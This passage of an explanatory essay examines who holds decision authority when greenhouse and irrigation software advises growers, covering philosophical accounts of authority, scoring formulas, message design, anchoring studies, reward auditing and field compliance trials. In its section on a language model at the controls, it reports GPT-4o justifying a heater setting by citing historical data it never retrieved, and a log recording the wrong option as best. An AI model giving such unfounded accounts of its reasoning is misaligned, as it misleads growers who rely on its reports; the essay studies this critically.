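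A grower who makes the decisions may still not hold the authority. A lender or buyer may require compliance, as when a bank finances a new greenhouse on condition that the grower follows a particular program's climate advice. The grower still operates the controls and could break the contract, but the bank has a right to demand that the grower follow the advice. This is Hobbes's exception, in which counsel becomes command because the person advised has promised to follow it.

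The command comes from the bank, because a program can't call in a loan. But the loan contract gives the program's output a force it lacked as plain advice. If the contract simply requires the grower to follow the program, the supplier can change what the grower must do by releasing an update, even though the supplier never signed the contract.

The reassuring argument therefore shows only that an advisory system has no formal authority, which remains true in all four cases. It uses "decides" first to mean performing the act and then to mean settling what happens, so it doesn't rule out practical authority. A system can have a lot of practical authority without operating any valves.

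### The argument from better performance

The opposite argument is that a system that outperforms the grower should make the decisions. This argument can be assessed without knowing whether any system does, which is a question for greenhouse trials.

Lange (2025) sets out the philosophical version, the track-record argument, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. According to this argument, if a source is reliably better than you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict. Mixing the two lowers your accuracy towards what it would be on your own.

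An invented example shows why this is persuasive. Suppose a farm faces 100 yes-or-no decisions. The software gets 90 right, the grower would get 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 decisions, and the software is right in 27 of those. A grower who always follows the software gets 90 right. One who keeps some independence by following their own judgement in a random half of the disagreements gets only 80 right.

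But growers don't have to override at random. A grower may know that a worker has just dosed the tank by hand, or that a sensor has been unreliable. If the grower correctly overrides 4 of the software's 7 mistakes in those disagreements and wrongly overrides 2 of its 27 good answers, the farm gets 92 right, two more than if it had always followed the software, even though the grower is the worse judge overall.

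Lange rejects the track-record argument for a similar reason, and proposes that people treat an AI's output as a strong reason alongside their own. They should defer to a reliable system unless the question lies outside its validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't use. This still demands a lot of growers. A feeling that the plants "look wrong" might count as such evidence, but a general dislike of the program wouldn't.

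An adviser can also be right without having authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example of a client who would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and the client isn't accountable to the adviser for refusing. Darwall takes this as a counterexample to Raz's account of authority.

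Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directives even if the authority has no right to demand it. A defender of Raz could also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional, since the client should follow them if the client wants the money but is free not to want it. A grower who owns the farm is in much the same position, since they can accept a smaller profit for a calmer season.

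On David Enoch's account, described in the same encyclopedia entry, exercising authority involves intending to give someone a reason to act and intending that they recognise this. If a climate program has no intentions, it can't exercise authority in this sense, however good its advice. An owner can still exercise authority by ordering the staff to follow the program.

Better performance can therefore give an owner a good reason to hand over a decision, but it doesn't entitle the software or its supplier to take that decision. The owner might also refuse, for three reasons.

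#### The program's goal may not be the grower's

A program can outperform a grower only at a specified goal, which is usually written as a formula. Van Straten, van Willigenburg and colleagues argue that growers' goals usually come down to maximising profit, which a program can calculate from auction prices and costs such as heating. They add that growers who focus on the crop's welfare often underestimate heating costs. Growers may therefore make more profit by following a formula than by following their own habits.

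A grower who rejects the program's recommendations may be protecting something that its formula omits, such as a buyer who wants the same quantity every week. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, say that defining the right objective and putting it into digital form remains difficult. The grower's rejections are a good way to notice an omission, and the farm can then add the buyer's requirement to the formula. Until it does, however well the program calculates, it fails Raz's requirement that directives rest on reasons that apply to the person who follows them.

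#### The record may not cover this crop or season

A program's success with cucumbers in spring is very little evidence that it will do well with peppers in winter. In the Wageningen thesis *Optimal management of energy resources in greenhouse crop production systems*, Van Beveren (2023) asks why growers' control computers still didn't use the optimal control methods that researchers had been publishing for decades. The reasons include a lack of reliable production models for the many crops that growers raise, growers' doubts about the models, and too few experiments showing an advantage.

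The best reply is that gaps in the software's record limit its authority without abolishing it. On Raz's account, authority applies to some matters and not others. The grower's record has gaps too, and a new variety may be as unfamiliar to the grower as to the program. The fair comparison is therefore between how well the grower and the program each judge unfamiliar cases.

Someone still has to judge whether the record covers this season. If the grower revisits that question before every recommendation, they are back to judging each case themselves. Raz answered a similar worry about rules by allowing exceptions only in clear cases. A farm could do this by agreeing before planting on exceptions such as a new variety, a failed sensor or weather outside the range of the trials.

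#### Deciding may be worth something in itself

Raz's account of authority excludes matters that people should decide themselves. Choosing a present for a parent is an example, even though a friend with better taste might pick a nicer one. Some growers may feel the same way about their crop. Van Straten (2000), in *Towards user accepted optimal control of greenhouse climate*, lists the need to leave growers some freedom to decide as one of the obstacles to more ambitious control, and van Beveren calls the desire for that freedom widely felt.

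This freedom matters more for some decisions than for others. Growers gave up moving the vents by hand decades ago, and few would want to do it again. Choosing a variety or deciding how hard to push a crop is closer to the craft of growing. The objection is also stronger for a grower who owns the farm than for an employee, because the owner would bear the cost of the employee's independence.

Another reply is that a grower who decides, for good reasons, to follow a program is still exercising their own judgement, only at a higher level. That's plausible as long as the grower can change their mind, which requires that they can still grow the crop without the program.

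Leaving decisions with the grower can also benefit the owner. Athey and colleagues adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the final decision to a person or to an AI. The person puts less effort into learning about the options if the AI makes the final decision.

For example, suppose the software finds the owner's best plan 60% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. The grower's favourite plan is worth 90% as much to the owner as the best one, and the owner's best plan gives the grower half as much satisfaction as their own favourite. The grower's effort reduces their satisfaction by half the square of that effort. Whoever has the final decision accepts the other's proposal if they have none of their own. In the model, the grower then finds their favourite plan 70% of the time if they have the final decision, but only 40% of the time if the software has it.

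| Who has the final decision | Calculation | Expected result (best plan = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grower | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Software | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Software, if the grower tried just as hard | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.85 |

Giving the software the final decision would be the better choice if the grower's effort stayed the same, but the effort falls by enough to make it the worse one. If the software found the best plan at least 90% of the time, the owner should let it decide however little effort the grower made, because even the grower's favourite plan is worth only 90% of the best one. Below that level, the owner also needs to know how the grower will respond, which the software's score doesn't measure.

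### Who sets the goal

In both arguments, authority must belong to either the grower or the system. Greenhouse engineers have tended to divide it between them. Van Straten proposes a "separation of responsibilities", in which an automatic controller handles short-term effects such as photosynthesis and transpiration, while the grower remains responsible for long-term effects on the crop, with help from decision support software.

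In Van Beveren's method for a four-hectare rose greenhouse in the Netherlands, the grower sets a minimum and maximum temperature and limits for humidity and CO2. One program finds the way to stay within these limits that uses the least energy, and a second finds the cheapest way for the boiler and other equipment to supply that energy. The programs don't predict the harvest, so they don't need the crop production models that growers distrust. The grower remains responsible for yield and income.

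The limits give the grower more control than they might seem to. On a cold night, a program that minimises energy use will tend to keep the greenhouse near its lowest permitted temperature. A grower who sets the lower limit at 17 °C has more or less chosen the night temperature, even though the program operates the heating.

An advisory system can leave the grower with less say if someone else controls its goal. Suppose that warmer nights would bring in an extra €0.50 of tomatoes per square metre over a season and use €0.40 of gas. A program that maximises profit recommends warmer nights. But if the supplier has set the program to count gas at one and a half times its price, to reduce emissions, the gas counts as €0.60 and the program recommends cooler nights.

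Each recommendation is correct for its goal, but the grower sees only a temperature on a screen. As with the tank's EC target, rejecting the advice doesn't change the goal behind it. To change the goal, someone has to change the weight on gas, and the grower first has to know that this weight exists.

The owner has the strongest claim to set this weight, because it's a commercial choice and the owner has the formal authority to make it. The owner will need the grower to explain what the crop can tolerate and the supplier to explain what the formula includes. A lender or buyer may add limits by contract. The people who choose the formula should meet Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor, which is that their interests don't conflict with those of the farm that takes the advice.

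A farm can check this only if the supplier discloses the weights, states who can change them and announces any change before it takes effect.

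## How a recommendation is computed and presented

To recommend a lower heating setpoint for the night, a program first has to check its sensor readings, estimate the condition of the crop, forecast the weather and prices, and simulate the effect of each possible setpoint. It then uses the weights in the formula to score the results, picks a setpoint and puts the recommendation into words. The recommendation can be clearly worded even if the program made a mistake at one of these steps.

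### From the sensor to the simulation

If three thermometers in the same compartment read 18.2, 18.4 and 24.0 °C, a program can discard the third reading because it is far from the other two. Similar checks catch a value that jumps faster than air can warm, or one that hasn't changed for hours. Some doubt remains even when every sensor works. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared several controllers in a miniature greenhouse and found it difficult to call any of them superior because the temperature sensor was accurate only to ±0.5 °C.

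The condition of the crop is harder to measure than the air temperature. *Automated analysis and textual summarization of time-varying references* (Naagarajan, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tomato greenhouse controller that estimates the fresh weight of the crop with an observer, a program that runs a model alongside the greenhouse and corrects it with measurements. The controller also uses a weather forecast and the price of energy, since the cost of keeping the greenhouse warm at night depends on both.

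Simulation predicts the climate each candidate action would produce, and the prediction depends on the model. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) gives an example from the same miniature greenhouse, which was at 27 °C and had a target of 30 °C. One model predicted that full heat would bring it to 30.08 °C, and another predicted 28.97 °C. A program using the first model might turn the heater down, while one using the second would keep it on full.

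Models also become less accurate outside the conditions they learned from. When Rasheed and colleagues trained models on temperatures up to 29.7 °C and tested them at up to 33.3 °C, errors increased for every model that had learned from data. The same problem arises in a farm's first heatwave, when the grower most wants advice.

### Scoring the candidates

The program then gives each candidate a score, usually with a formula like this:

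J = pY − (c₁H + c₂E + c₃C) − (λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …)

The score is crop value minus running costs minus penalties. Y is the harvest the period is expected to add, and p is its price. H, E and C are the heat, electricity and CO2 used, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are their prices. Each v measures how far, or for how long, the climate goes beyond a safe limit, and each λ sets the penalty for that.

Published versions leave out different terms. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) counts the costs of heating, CO2 and lamp electricity in a tomato greenhouse, while *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) counts only heating and CO2 for lettuce. The prices also need checking. *Data-Driven Greenhouse Climate Regulation in Lettuce Cultivation* (2025) takes its prices from earlier work in Dutch guilders, which the euro replaced in 2002, and its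 heat costs about one euro cent per kilowatt-hour. This does no harm when researchers compare controllers in simulation, but a farm that kept those prices would get advice to heat far too much.

In this example with illustrative numbers, a one-hectare tomato greenhouse has a setpoint of 18 °C on a twelve-hour night when it is 4 °C outside. The program also evaluates 16 °C. If the greenhouse loses 5 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside, it needs 8,400 kWh of heat at 18 °C and 7,200 kWh at 16 °C. Heat costs €0.07 per kWh.

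| Euros per hectare, one night (illustrative) | 18 °C | 16 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Crop value added | 900 | 860 |
| Heat | −588 | −504 |
| Electricity | −20 | −20 |
| CO2 (no dosing at night) | 0 | 0 |
| Profit | 292 | 336 |
| Humidity penalty | 0 | −20 |
| Score | 292 | 316 |

A night at 16 °C instead of 18 °C saves €84 of heat and loses €40 of crop, for a net gain of €44. But cool air holds less moisture, and in the simulation the humidity stays above its limit for two hours before dawn. A penalty of €10 for each of those hours reduces the gain to €24, and any penalty above €22 an hour would make 18 °C the better choice.

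The farm doesn't actually pay that penalty. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control* includes it because a bad climate can cause disease, which reduces the harvest, and the crop model doesn't include disease. The designers chose penalties large enough to discourage violations but of the same order of magnitude as the monetary amounts, so that neither would dominate. This is a reasonable way to tune a program, but it means the number that decides between 16 and 18 °C may be an engineer's judgement about the risk of disease in someone else's crop.

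*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) keeps profit and climate violations separate, which is also the better way to present them to a grower. A grower can judge "€44 more profit and two humid hours", whereas "€24 better" combines real money with a penalty the grower never chose.

Picking the highest score can hide an option that scored almost as well. If the program also tried 17 °C, halfway between the other two temperatures, the profit would be €314. If the humidity also stayed within its limit, so that there was no penalty, the program would rank 16 °C first by only €2, which is much less than the likely error in the crop value. A grower worried about mould would sensibly choose 17 °C, provided the screen shows it.

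### What the message should contain

A program could report the result of this calculation badly:

> Night climate suboptimal. AI-optimised strategy available (92% confidence). Apply now?

Or it could report it like this:

> Lower tonight's heating setpoint from 18 to 16 °C, from 19:00 to 07:00.
>
> Reason: after two dull days the crop has little sugar to grow on, so a warm night would add little growth.
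>
> Expected gain: €44 per hectare (€84 saved on heating minus €40 in lost crop), likely between €24 and €64.
>
> Drawback: about two hours above the humidity limit before dawn.
>
> Alternative: 17 °C gains about €22 and stays within the limit.
>
> Please answer by 18:30. Otherwise the setpoint stays at 18 °C.

A grower can't tell from the first message what they are being asked to approve. Its "92% confidence" could refer to the weather forecast, the crop model or the chance that the new strategy beats the old one. The second message gives the action and its size, so a grower can see at once that the change is two degrees.

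The reason lets the grower catch a false premise. For instance, if the lamps ran on both dull days, the crop isn't short of sugar. The range comes from the crop estimate, which assumes the cooler night could cost €20 to €60 of crop. If the range had run from a loss of €50 to a gain of €140, the same €44 would be a much weaker reason to act.

The expiry time matters because the calculation uses an afternoon forecast. Someone who approves the message at midnight would be approving a plan for a night that is already half over. The last line shows the grower whether it's safe to ignore the message, as it is here. For a stopped irrigation pump, an accurate last line would be that the plants will start to wilt if the message is ignored.

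A phone's lock screen can't fit all this, so the action and the deadline should come first and the rest can follow. Some recommendations, such as one expected to gain €2, aren't worth sending. The gain is within the error of the calculation, and growers who get many messages like that may stop reading the ones that matter.

### Showing the advice before or after the grower decides

A grower who opens this message sees 16 °C before thinking about the night temperature. Psychologists call the influence of a first number on later estimates anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathology experts by comparing their initial assessments with those they gave after seeing an AI's. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A grower who had planned 18 °C and moved by the same proportion would end up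 at about 17 °C. That might be a good compromise, but it requires the grower to have chosen a figure before seeing the recommendation.

An obvious remedy is to ask for the grower's figure before showing the recommendation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order in a simulated court. The 150 participants judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the third. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

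But the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% gave the right verdict, which wasn't significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, those who committed first again made a better first judgement and then lost much of that advantage. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a third person should look at the disagreements. On a farm, this could be the consultant who visits every two weeks, if the software keeps the grower's original figure.

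Experiments with doctors have had mixed results on whether AI advice should come before or after the doctor's own diagnosis. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, doctors diagnosed most accurately, and were better at telling good advice from bad, when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 doctors and found no significant difference in overall scores between seeing the AI's advice first (85%) and seeing it second (82%), compared with 75% without the AI. The doctors who saw the AI's advice first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

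In the trial, the doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI system. Its analysis showed signs of relying on those answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. A greenhouse system that uses a language model should therefore finish its own calculation before the grower's 18 °C goes into the prompt.

Another design shows the program's advice only when it differs from the person's own decision. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When people saw its advice only if it differed from their own answer, they were right 93.2% of the time, not significantly different from when they saw the advice straight away. Across their three experiments, they conclude that delaying advice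 can reduce over-reliance, but that people then reject more correct advice.

Withholding advice when the person and the AI agree also hides shared mistakes. In about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, the person made the same error, so no advice appeared and nobody had a reason to look again. This could be worse in a greenhouse, where the grower and the program may rely on the same faulty sensor.

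Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can also make them less willing to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an analysis of only 27 people, that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether the person or the AI was right. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI advice may help most when it disrupts people's work least.

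None of these experiments involved growers, so they can only suggest a design. Asking the grower first seems worthwhile for a weekly climate strategy, where there is time to think and a mistake lasts for days. It would be a nuisance for forty small doses a day and a bad idea when a pump has failed.

### A language layer for a greenhouse controller

The model predictive controller that Naagarajan and colleagues worked with plans the temperature, CO2 and humidity for every five minutes of the next day. That comes to 864 values, far more than a grower wants to read. The researchers built a system that describes the plan in words, arguing that growers may be slow to adopt such controllers partly because they find them hard to understand.

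The system turns planned curves into text in three stages. First, an algorithm finds the points where each curve changes direction. A template then turns each stretch between two such points into a sentence with its times and values. Finally, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, condenses the sentences into a short summary. The designers used templates for the detailed version to keep the numbers and terms consistent, and they set GPT-4 to vary its wording as little as possible.

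The plans were for tomatoes in a simulated greenhouse, modelled on one at Humboldt University of Berlin and run with weather data from March to October 2011. To test the first stage, the researchers compared the changes the algorithm found with those they had marked by eye. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if an algorithm finds every change and adds no false ones. Their preferred method scored 0.59 for temperature, 0.55 for CO2 and 0.53 for humidity. The best standard method they had tried scored 0.09 to 0.36.

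Those scores still leave many errors. According to the paper, the method found all the peaks and lows. If it did find every change the researchers had marked, an F1 of 0.55 implies that about six in ten of the changes it reported were ones they hadn't marked.

In the sample texts for 13 June 2011, the detailed version describes ten successive "sharp" rises and falls in CO2 between 10:35 and 19:05, although the planned level stays between 964 and 975 parts per million throughout. It also describes a fall of 4 parts per million over three hours in the early morning as "sharp". The labels come from fixed thresholds for the slope of the curve, and nobody seems to have checked whether such changes matter to growers.

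The summaries are easier to read but not always more useful. One reports that the crop's biomass rose "from 14 kg/m² to 14 kg/m²". Two summaries based on different algorithms give different starting temperatures for the same 13 June plan, 14 °C and 16 °C, so at least one is wrong.

The researchers used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare 50 summaries with the detailed texts they came from. The average score was 0.82, which shows that GPT-4 mostly kept to the text it was given. The test didn't measure whether that text was right or whether the summary would help anyone run a greenhouse. No growers took part, and the researchers left evaluation by people to future work.

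A bigger limitation is that the language layer receives only the planned curves, not the prices, the penalties or the scores of the plans that the controller rejected. So it can report to a grower that the temperature will fall to 14 °C by midnight, but it lacks the information to explain why.

### A language model at the controls

Rasheed and colleagues gave a language model a larger role. Their greenhouse was an acrylic box of 50 × 50 × 60 cm with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. At each step, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, received the current, outside and target temperatures. It replied with a heater setting, a fan setting (on or off) and a short reason. The settings went straight to the equipment, but the same reply could serve as a recommendation.

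The language model was tested without extra tools, with a database of earlier runs, and with models that could predict the effect of each setting. All the versions could follow a changing target temperature. The extra tools changed how the language model used the heater and fan but didn't reliably make it more accurate. In the companion study, a conventional model predictive controller had the lowest average error, although the best language-model version behaved very similarly.

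The most promising result for growers is that they could change the balance between two aims in plain words, without editing a formula. When the prompt made minimal use of the fan the first priority, all the versions that used a prediction model ran the fan less. They also followed the target less closely when it fell, because the fan was the main way to cool the box. However, "first priority" is a much vaguer instruction than a penalty of €10 an hour.

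The tests covered only temperature, in a box smaller than most kitchen cupboards, and neither paper reports that any growers used the system. The tests therefore don't show whether a grower would find the reasons convincing or notice when they were wrong.

In one published example, the prompt told the model to use records of an earlier run, but the query for those records never ran. The box was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. The model set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which would have drawn in air at 22.6 °C, and cited "historical data" as its justification. The researchers call the setting arbitrary and recommend a check that blocks any action unless the model has retrieved at least one row of data.

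The paper presents the other example as a success. The model tested four heater settings to get from 27 to 30 °C. The predicted result was 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80%, but 80% is wrongly recorded in the log as closest to the target. The stated reason for rejecting full heat was that it could overshoot, but the predicted overshoot was 0.08 °C, much less than the sensor's error.

### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

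In both examples, a reader who saw only the final sentence would have found it sensible. A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, so there is no guarantee that it matches the calculation that led to the action. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a grower still can't detect a mistake from the wording. Rasheed and colleagues' best idea is to print the prompt, the queries, the retrieved data and the decision next to the reason, which allowed them to spot the missing records.

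A correct recommendation doesn't prove that the system used the sensor data. *AgriSense* (2026) describes a model that combines language and sensor inputs to support decisions in a virtual greenhouse. A version trained without any sensor data still gave the expected intervention in all 44 test cases, although it picked the right zone only 69% of the time. If that version had cited humidity to explain its recommendations, the explanation could have sounded right even though humidity had played no part in them.

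Other tools explain a model's choice by analyzing its inputs and outputs instead of having it generate a reason. Bashir and Henna (2025), in *Explainable AI for Smart Greenhouse Control*, trained a neural network to choose equipment settings and used two such methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each sensor reading contributed to a choice. These estimates could show a grower that a vent opened mainly because of humidity, but not what opening it costs or what the program would have done if gas had been half the price.

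A program that scores candidates can take a better explanation directly from its calculation. "€84 less heat, €40 less crop" is the difference between two columns of the earlier table, and a template can print it without a language model. The explanation is only as good as the crop model and the prices, but it always describes the calculation that the program ran.

Growers may gain less from explanations than designers hope. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Explanations can still be worth having because they let the grower dispute the goal behind a recommendation.

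### Auditing what a controller pursues

Reinforcement learning makes a recommendation harder to explain. A trained controller takes in the readings and outputs a heater setting without drawing up a table of candidates and scores, and its goal exists only in the reward that its developers used during training. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (Bie, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes splitting that reward into named parts and recording each one.

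The score has seven parts. Two measure how close the temperature is to a target and whether heating and ventilation push it in the right direction. The others cover CO2 dosing, humidity, lamps, screens and how hard the equipment works. The CO2 part, for example, rewards dosing only when there is enough daylight, the vents are mostly closed and the CO2 level is below 800 parts per million. A grower could read that rule and judge whether they agree with it.

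An audit of the reward can uncover a preference that no explanation of a single night's setpoint would reveal. For example, the temperature part of the reward gives the controller 0.1 × (1 − d/5) every 15 minutes, where d is the distance in degrees from the target and the minimum is zero. The night target for tomatoes is 18.5 °C, so 15 minutes at 18 °C earns 0.09, while 15 minutes at 16 °C earns 0.05. This part of the reward favours the warmer night however dull the last two days have been.

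The audit also influences the controller, because its seven parts make up 30% of the reward used in training. The other 70% is the simulator's usual mix of growth revenue and energy cost. Adding the seven parts did no visible harm. All nine training runs beat a standard rule-based controller, and the average score for tomatoes was 169.5, compared with 168.8 under the usual reward alone. A supplier who wanted to report a controller's goal without changing it could record the parts but give them no weight in the reward.

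Bie and colleagues also tried to summarise each controller as a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the weather and climate that is short enough for a grower to check. With the named parts in the reward, the tree reproduced 84% of the variation in how the controller used the thermal screen, up from 65%, and 84% for the lamps, up from 63%. Wind speed was the most important input in the tree for the lamps. This may be a quirk of the simulated weather, but a grower who saw it would be right to ask why wind should affect the lamps.

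The improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted the simulator to match records from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in which teams grew real crops with the help of algorithms. Trees then reproduced about 94% of the controllers' behaviour with either reward. Making the simulator more like a real greenhouse seems to have improved readability more than naming the parts of the reward did.

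They then scored the competition's real records with the same seven parts. Among six cucumber teams, those with higher scores tended to have higher yields, but with so few teams this could be chance. In the two tomato competitions, the link was weak. So a controller can score well on every part and still grow a mediocre crop. The part for equipment use adds up simulated control signals, not metered energy, so it doesn't measure cost either.

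The audit is meant for growers and control engineers, but the paper tests the method only on simulations and old records. For growers, the most useful version would probably be a single page listing each part of the reward with its target and weight, because most growers have an opinion about a night target of 18.5 °C, while few can evaluate a neural network.

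## Whether growers act on recommendations

When the system recommends lowering the night temperature from 18 to 16 °C, the grower can follow the recommendation, adapt it or ignore it. Adapting it might mean setting 17 °C or waiting until midnight. The grower can also stop using the system.

Compliance, the share of recommendations that growers carry out, covers only the first of these responses. It is zero for a grower who always moves the setpoint one degree towards the advice but never all the way, even though the advice influences the setpoint every night. It also includes cases where a grower had already planned to set the recommended 16 °C, so the advice changed nothing. Researchers have to compare growers who get advice with similar growers who don't to find out whether it changes what they do.

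It's also hard to tell why a grower didn't follow a recommendation. They may have disagreed with it, agreed but lacked the time or money to act on it, or not seen it. The log shows the same unchanged setpoint in all three cases.

The evidence in this section comes from open-field farms. Soil stores water and nutrients, so a late or missed action usually does less harm there than in hydroponics.

### 590 scheduled waterings in Jordan

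In an irrigation tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, software schedules the watering and people turn the valves. *Design and User-Centered Field Evaluation of an Accessible Precision Irrigation Tool* describes an unusually direct test of whether users follow its schedule. Two employees of a research farm in northern Jordan, an irrigation engineer and a local labourer, used the tool there for 11 weeks, from May to July 2023, on 0.8 hectares of young grape vines and okra.

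The researchers kept three records of each watering. The software logged when a valve should open and close, the app logged when a participant confirmed doing it, and a pressure sensor behind the valve showed when the water actually started and stopped. The pressure sensors were for the experiment. To keep the tool cheap, its designers based the schedule entirely on what users reported.

| What happened | Events | Share |
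|---|---|---|
| Carried out and confirmed in the app | 301 | 51% |
| Skipped and correctly shown as skipped | 249 | 42% |
| App and sensor disagreed | 40 | 7% |
| Total | 590 | 100% |

The paper's main result is that users correctly confirmed 93% of the scheduled events. This figure is the sum of the first two rows, so it measures how accurately people reported what they did. Compliance was 51%. In the remaining 40 cases, someone had probably either worked the valve and forgotten to confirm it, or confirmed it without working the valve.

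Most of the skipped waterings fell on weekends, holidays, days of planting or harvesting, or days of planned maintenance. One participant said they were at the mosque on Fridays from 11:30 to 1:30. Less often, the phone lost its signal, other work ran late or somebody forgot to check the app. Once, debris clogged the pipe that drew water from the pond. None of these reasons involved doubt about the advice, and a better calculation of the crop's water needs wouldn't have prevented the skipped waterings, though a calendar might have.

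The instructions also affected the compliance figure. The researchers told participants to skip a watering whenever they couldn't do it, and to note why. One researcher wrote to them that understanding why they skipped an event mattered more than having them follow every one. A stricter manager would probably have got higher compliance, but perhaps less honest reporting.

### How the schedule corrected itself

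A tool with 51% compliance can still work if it accounts for the cases where users don't comply. Without soil moisture sensors, the software kept a running calculation of the water in the soil, adding what users said they had applied and subtracting what the crop and the weather had removed. Each night it used that balance to set the next day's schedule.

Suppose the okra uses 5 mm of water a day. If nobody waters on Tuesday and the app records this correctly, the software starts Wednesday's calculation 5 mm lower and schedules about 10 mm. But if someone confirms Tuesday's watering without opening the valve, the software still schedules 5 mm for Wednesday. The soil is then 5 mm drier than the software calculates, and no sensor will detect the error. Accurate reporting therefore matters more than compliance in this design, which is a fair reason for the researchers to emphasise the 93%.

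They also planned for the most likely mistake, which was a user forgetting to confirm that they had closed a valve. If the app still showed the valve as open at midnight, the software assumed that the crop had received no water. That can waste water, but it avoids leaving the plants dry. The mistake happened on two days in the first half of the trial. After several days of missed waterings, the participants' daily totals always returned to the schedule.

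Even the waterings that people carried out differed slightly from the software's schedule. The typical valve opened eight minutes late and closed three minutes late. The median watering lasted 102% of the scheduled time by the app's record, but 88% by the pressure sensors. Part of the difference is that the pipes need time to fill after a valve opens. The software didn't allow for this, so it tended to overestimate how much water the plants had received. One participant dealt with the delays by reading the schedule each morning, setting an alarm for 15 minutes before each watering and phoning the other to open the valves.

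This kind of self-correction would be much harder in hydroponics. Soil can hold enough water to cover a missed watering until the next day, but lettuce in a thin film of solution soon dries out when the flow stops, and doubling the supply the next day doesn't help. A tool that relies on people to turn valves, and allows for them failing to do so nearly half the time, suits crops with a large reserve of water. In a greenhouse, the same approach would be safer for a decision such as a weekly EC target, where the old setting stays in force if nobody acts.

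The trial in Jordan didn't test whether the tool saves water. The often-quoted 44% saving comes from an earlier trial in Morocco, where automatic valves carried out the schedule and the yield was 9% lower. The evidence about the crop in Jordan is one participant's remark that the plants were growing as well as those elsewhere on the farm.

It also did not test the fourth response, because the two participants had agreed to use the tool for the whole experiment and could not drop it. They also worked at a farm that regularly tests new equipment, so other farmers might have less patience with an app that sends a reminder every five minutes.

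### Reading the advice without following it

Between 2016 and 2020, a project in Slovenia's Vipava Valley gave irrigation advice to 35 farms, most of which grew fruit. Before it began, about three-quarters of the farmers decided when to water purely from experience. The project put a moisture sensor in each farm's soil, emailed the farmers recommendations for the next five days and showed the sensor readings on a website.

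By 2020, 83% of the farmers said they used the system and 66% were very satisfied with it. However, 49% said they still watered for as long as before, while 40% said they now watered more often for shorter periods. In the previous year, only 40% had used the recommendations more than five times, and the researchers concluded that the advice had barely affected how much water the farms used.

Many farmers couldn't convert the recommended amount of water into hours of running their equipment because they didn't know how much water it delivered. The recommendations also depended on the crop's growth stage, which farmers had to update themselves. Only five did so in 2019, so most of the others received less accurate advice. Some farmers thought the system recommended too much water. They were used to watering rarely and heavily, so daily watering looked excessive even when the total was lower.

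The website's most popular page showed soil moisture. Many farmers seem to have accepted the measurements but made their own watering decisions. Counting followed recommendations would class this as failure, but it is a change from watering by experience alone, and it may be a sensible one when the measurements are more reliable than the advice.

Nobody can calculate compliance for this trial, because 91% of the farmers didn't keep their irrigation diaries regularly. The project estimated a 25% water saving by simulating farmers following a more sparing irrigation strategy, so the figure shows what the advice could achieve if farmers acted on it.

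### Taking the cheap part of the advice

Fertiliser trials come closer to measuring influence because they include farmers who didn't receive the tailored advice. *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in northern Nigeria of Nutrient Expert, a program that government farm advisers run on a tablet or phone. It uses a field's history, soil and prices to recommend how much fertiliser a maize farmer should apply, and gives general advice on when and where to apply it.

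The trial included 792 households in 99 villages. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the villages to the standard national recommendation, a third to tailored advice with an expected profit, and a third to the same tailored advice plus information on how much that profit could vary with the price of maize. After two years, the two groups with tailored advice differed from the group with the standard recommendation as follows.

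| Difference from standard advice | Tailored advice | Tailored advice with price risk |
|---|---|---|
| Put fertiliser in spots beside the plants | +14 percentage points | +23 percentage points |
| Split the nitrogen into several doses | +15 percentage points | +19 percentage points |
| Applied fertiliser at sowing | +17 percentage points | +18 percentage points |
| Combined fertiliser with manure | +11 percentage points | +12 percentage points |
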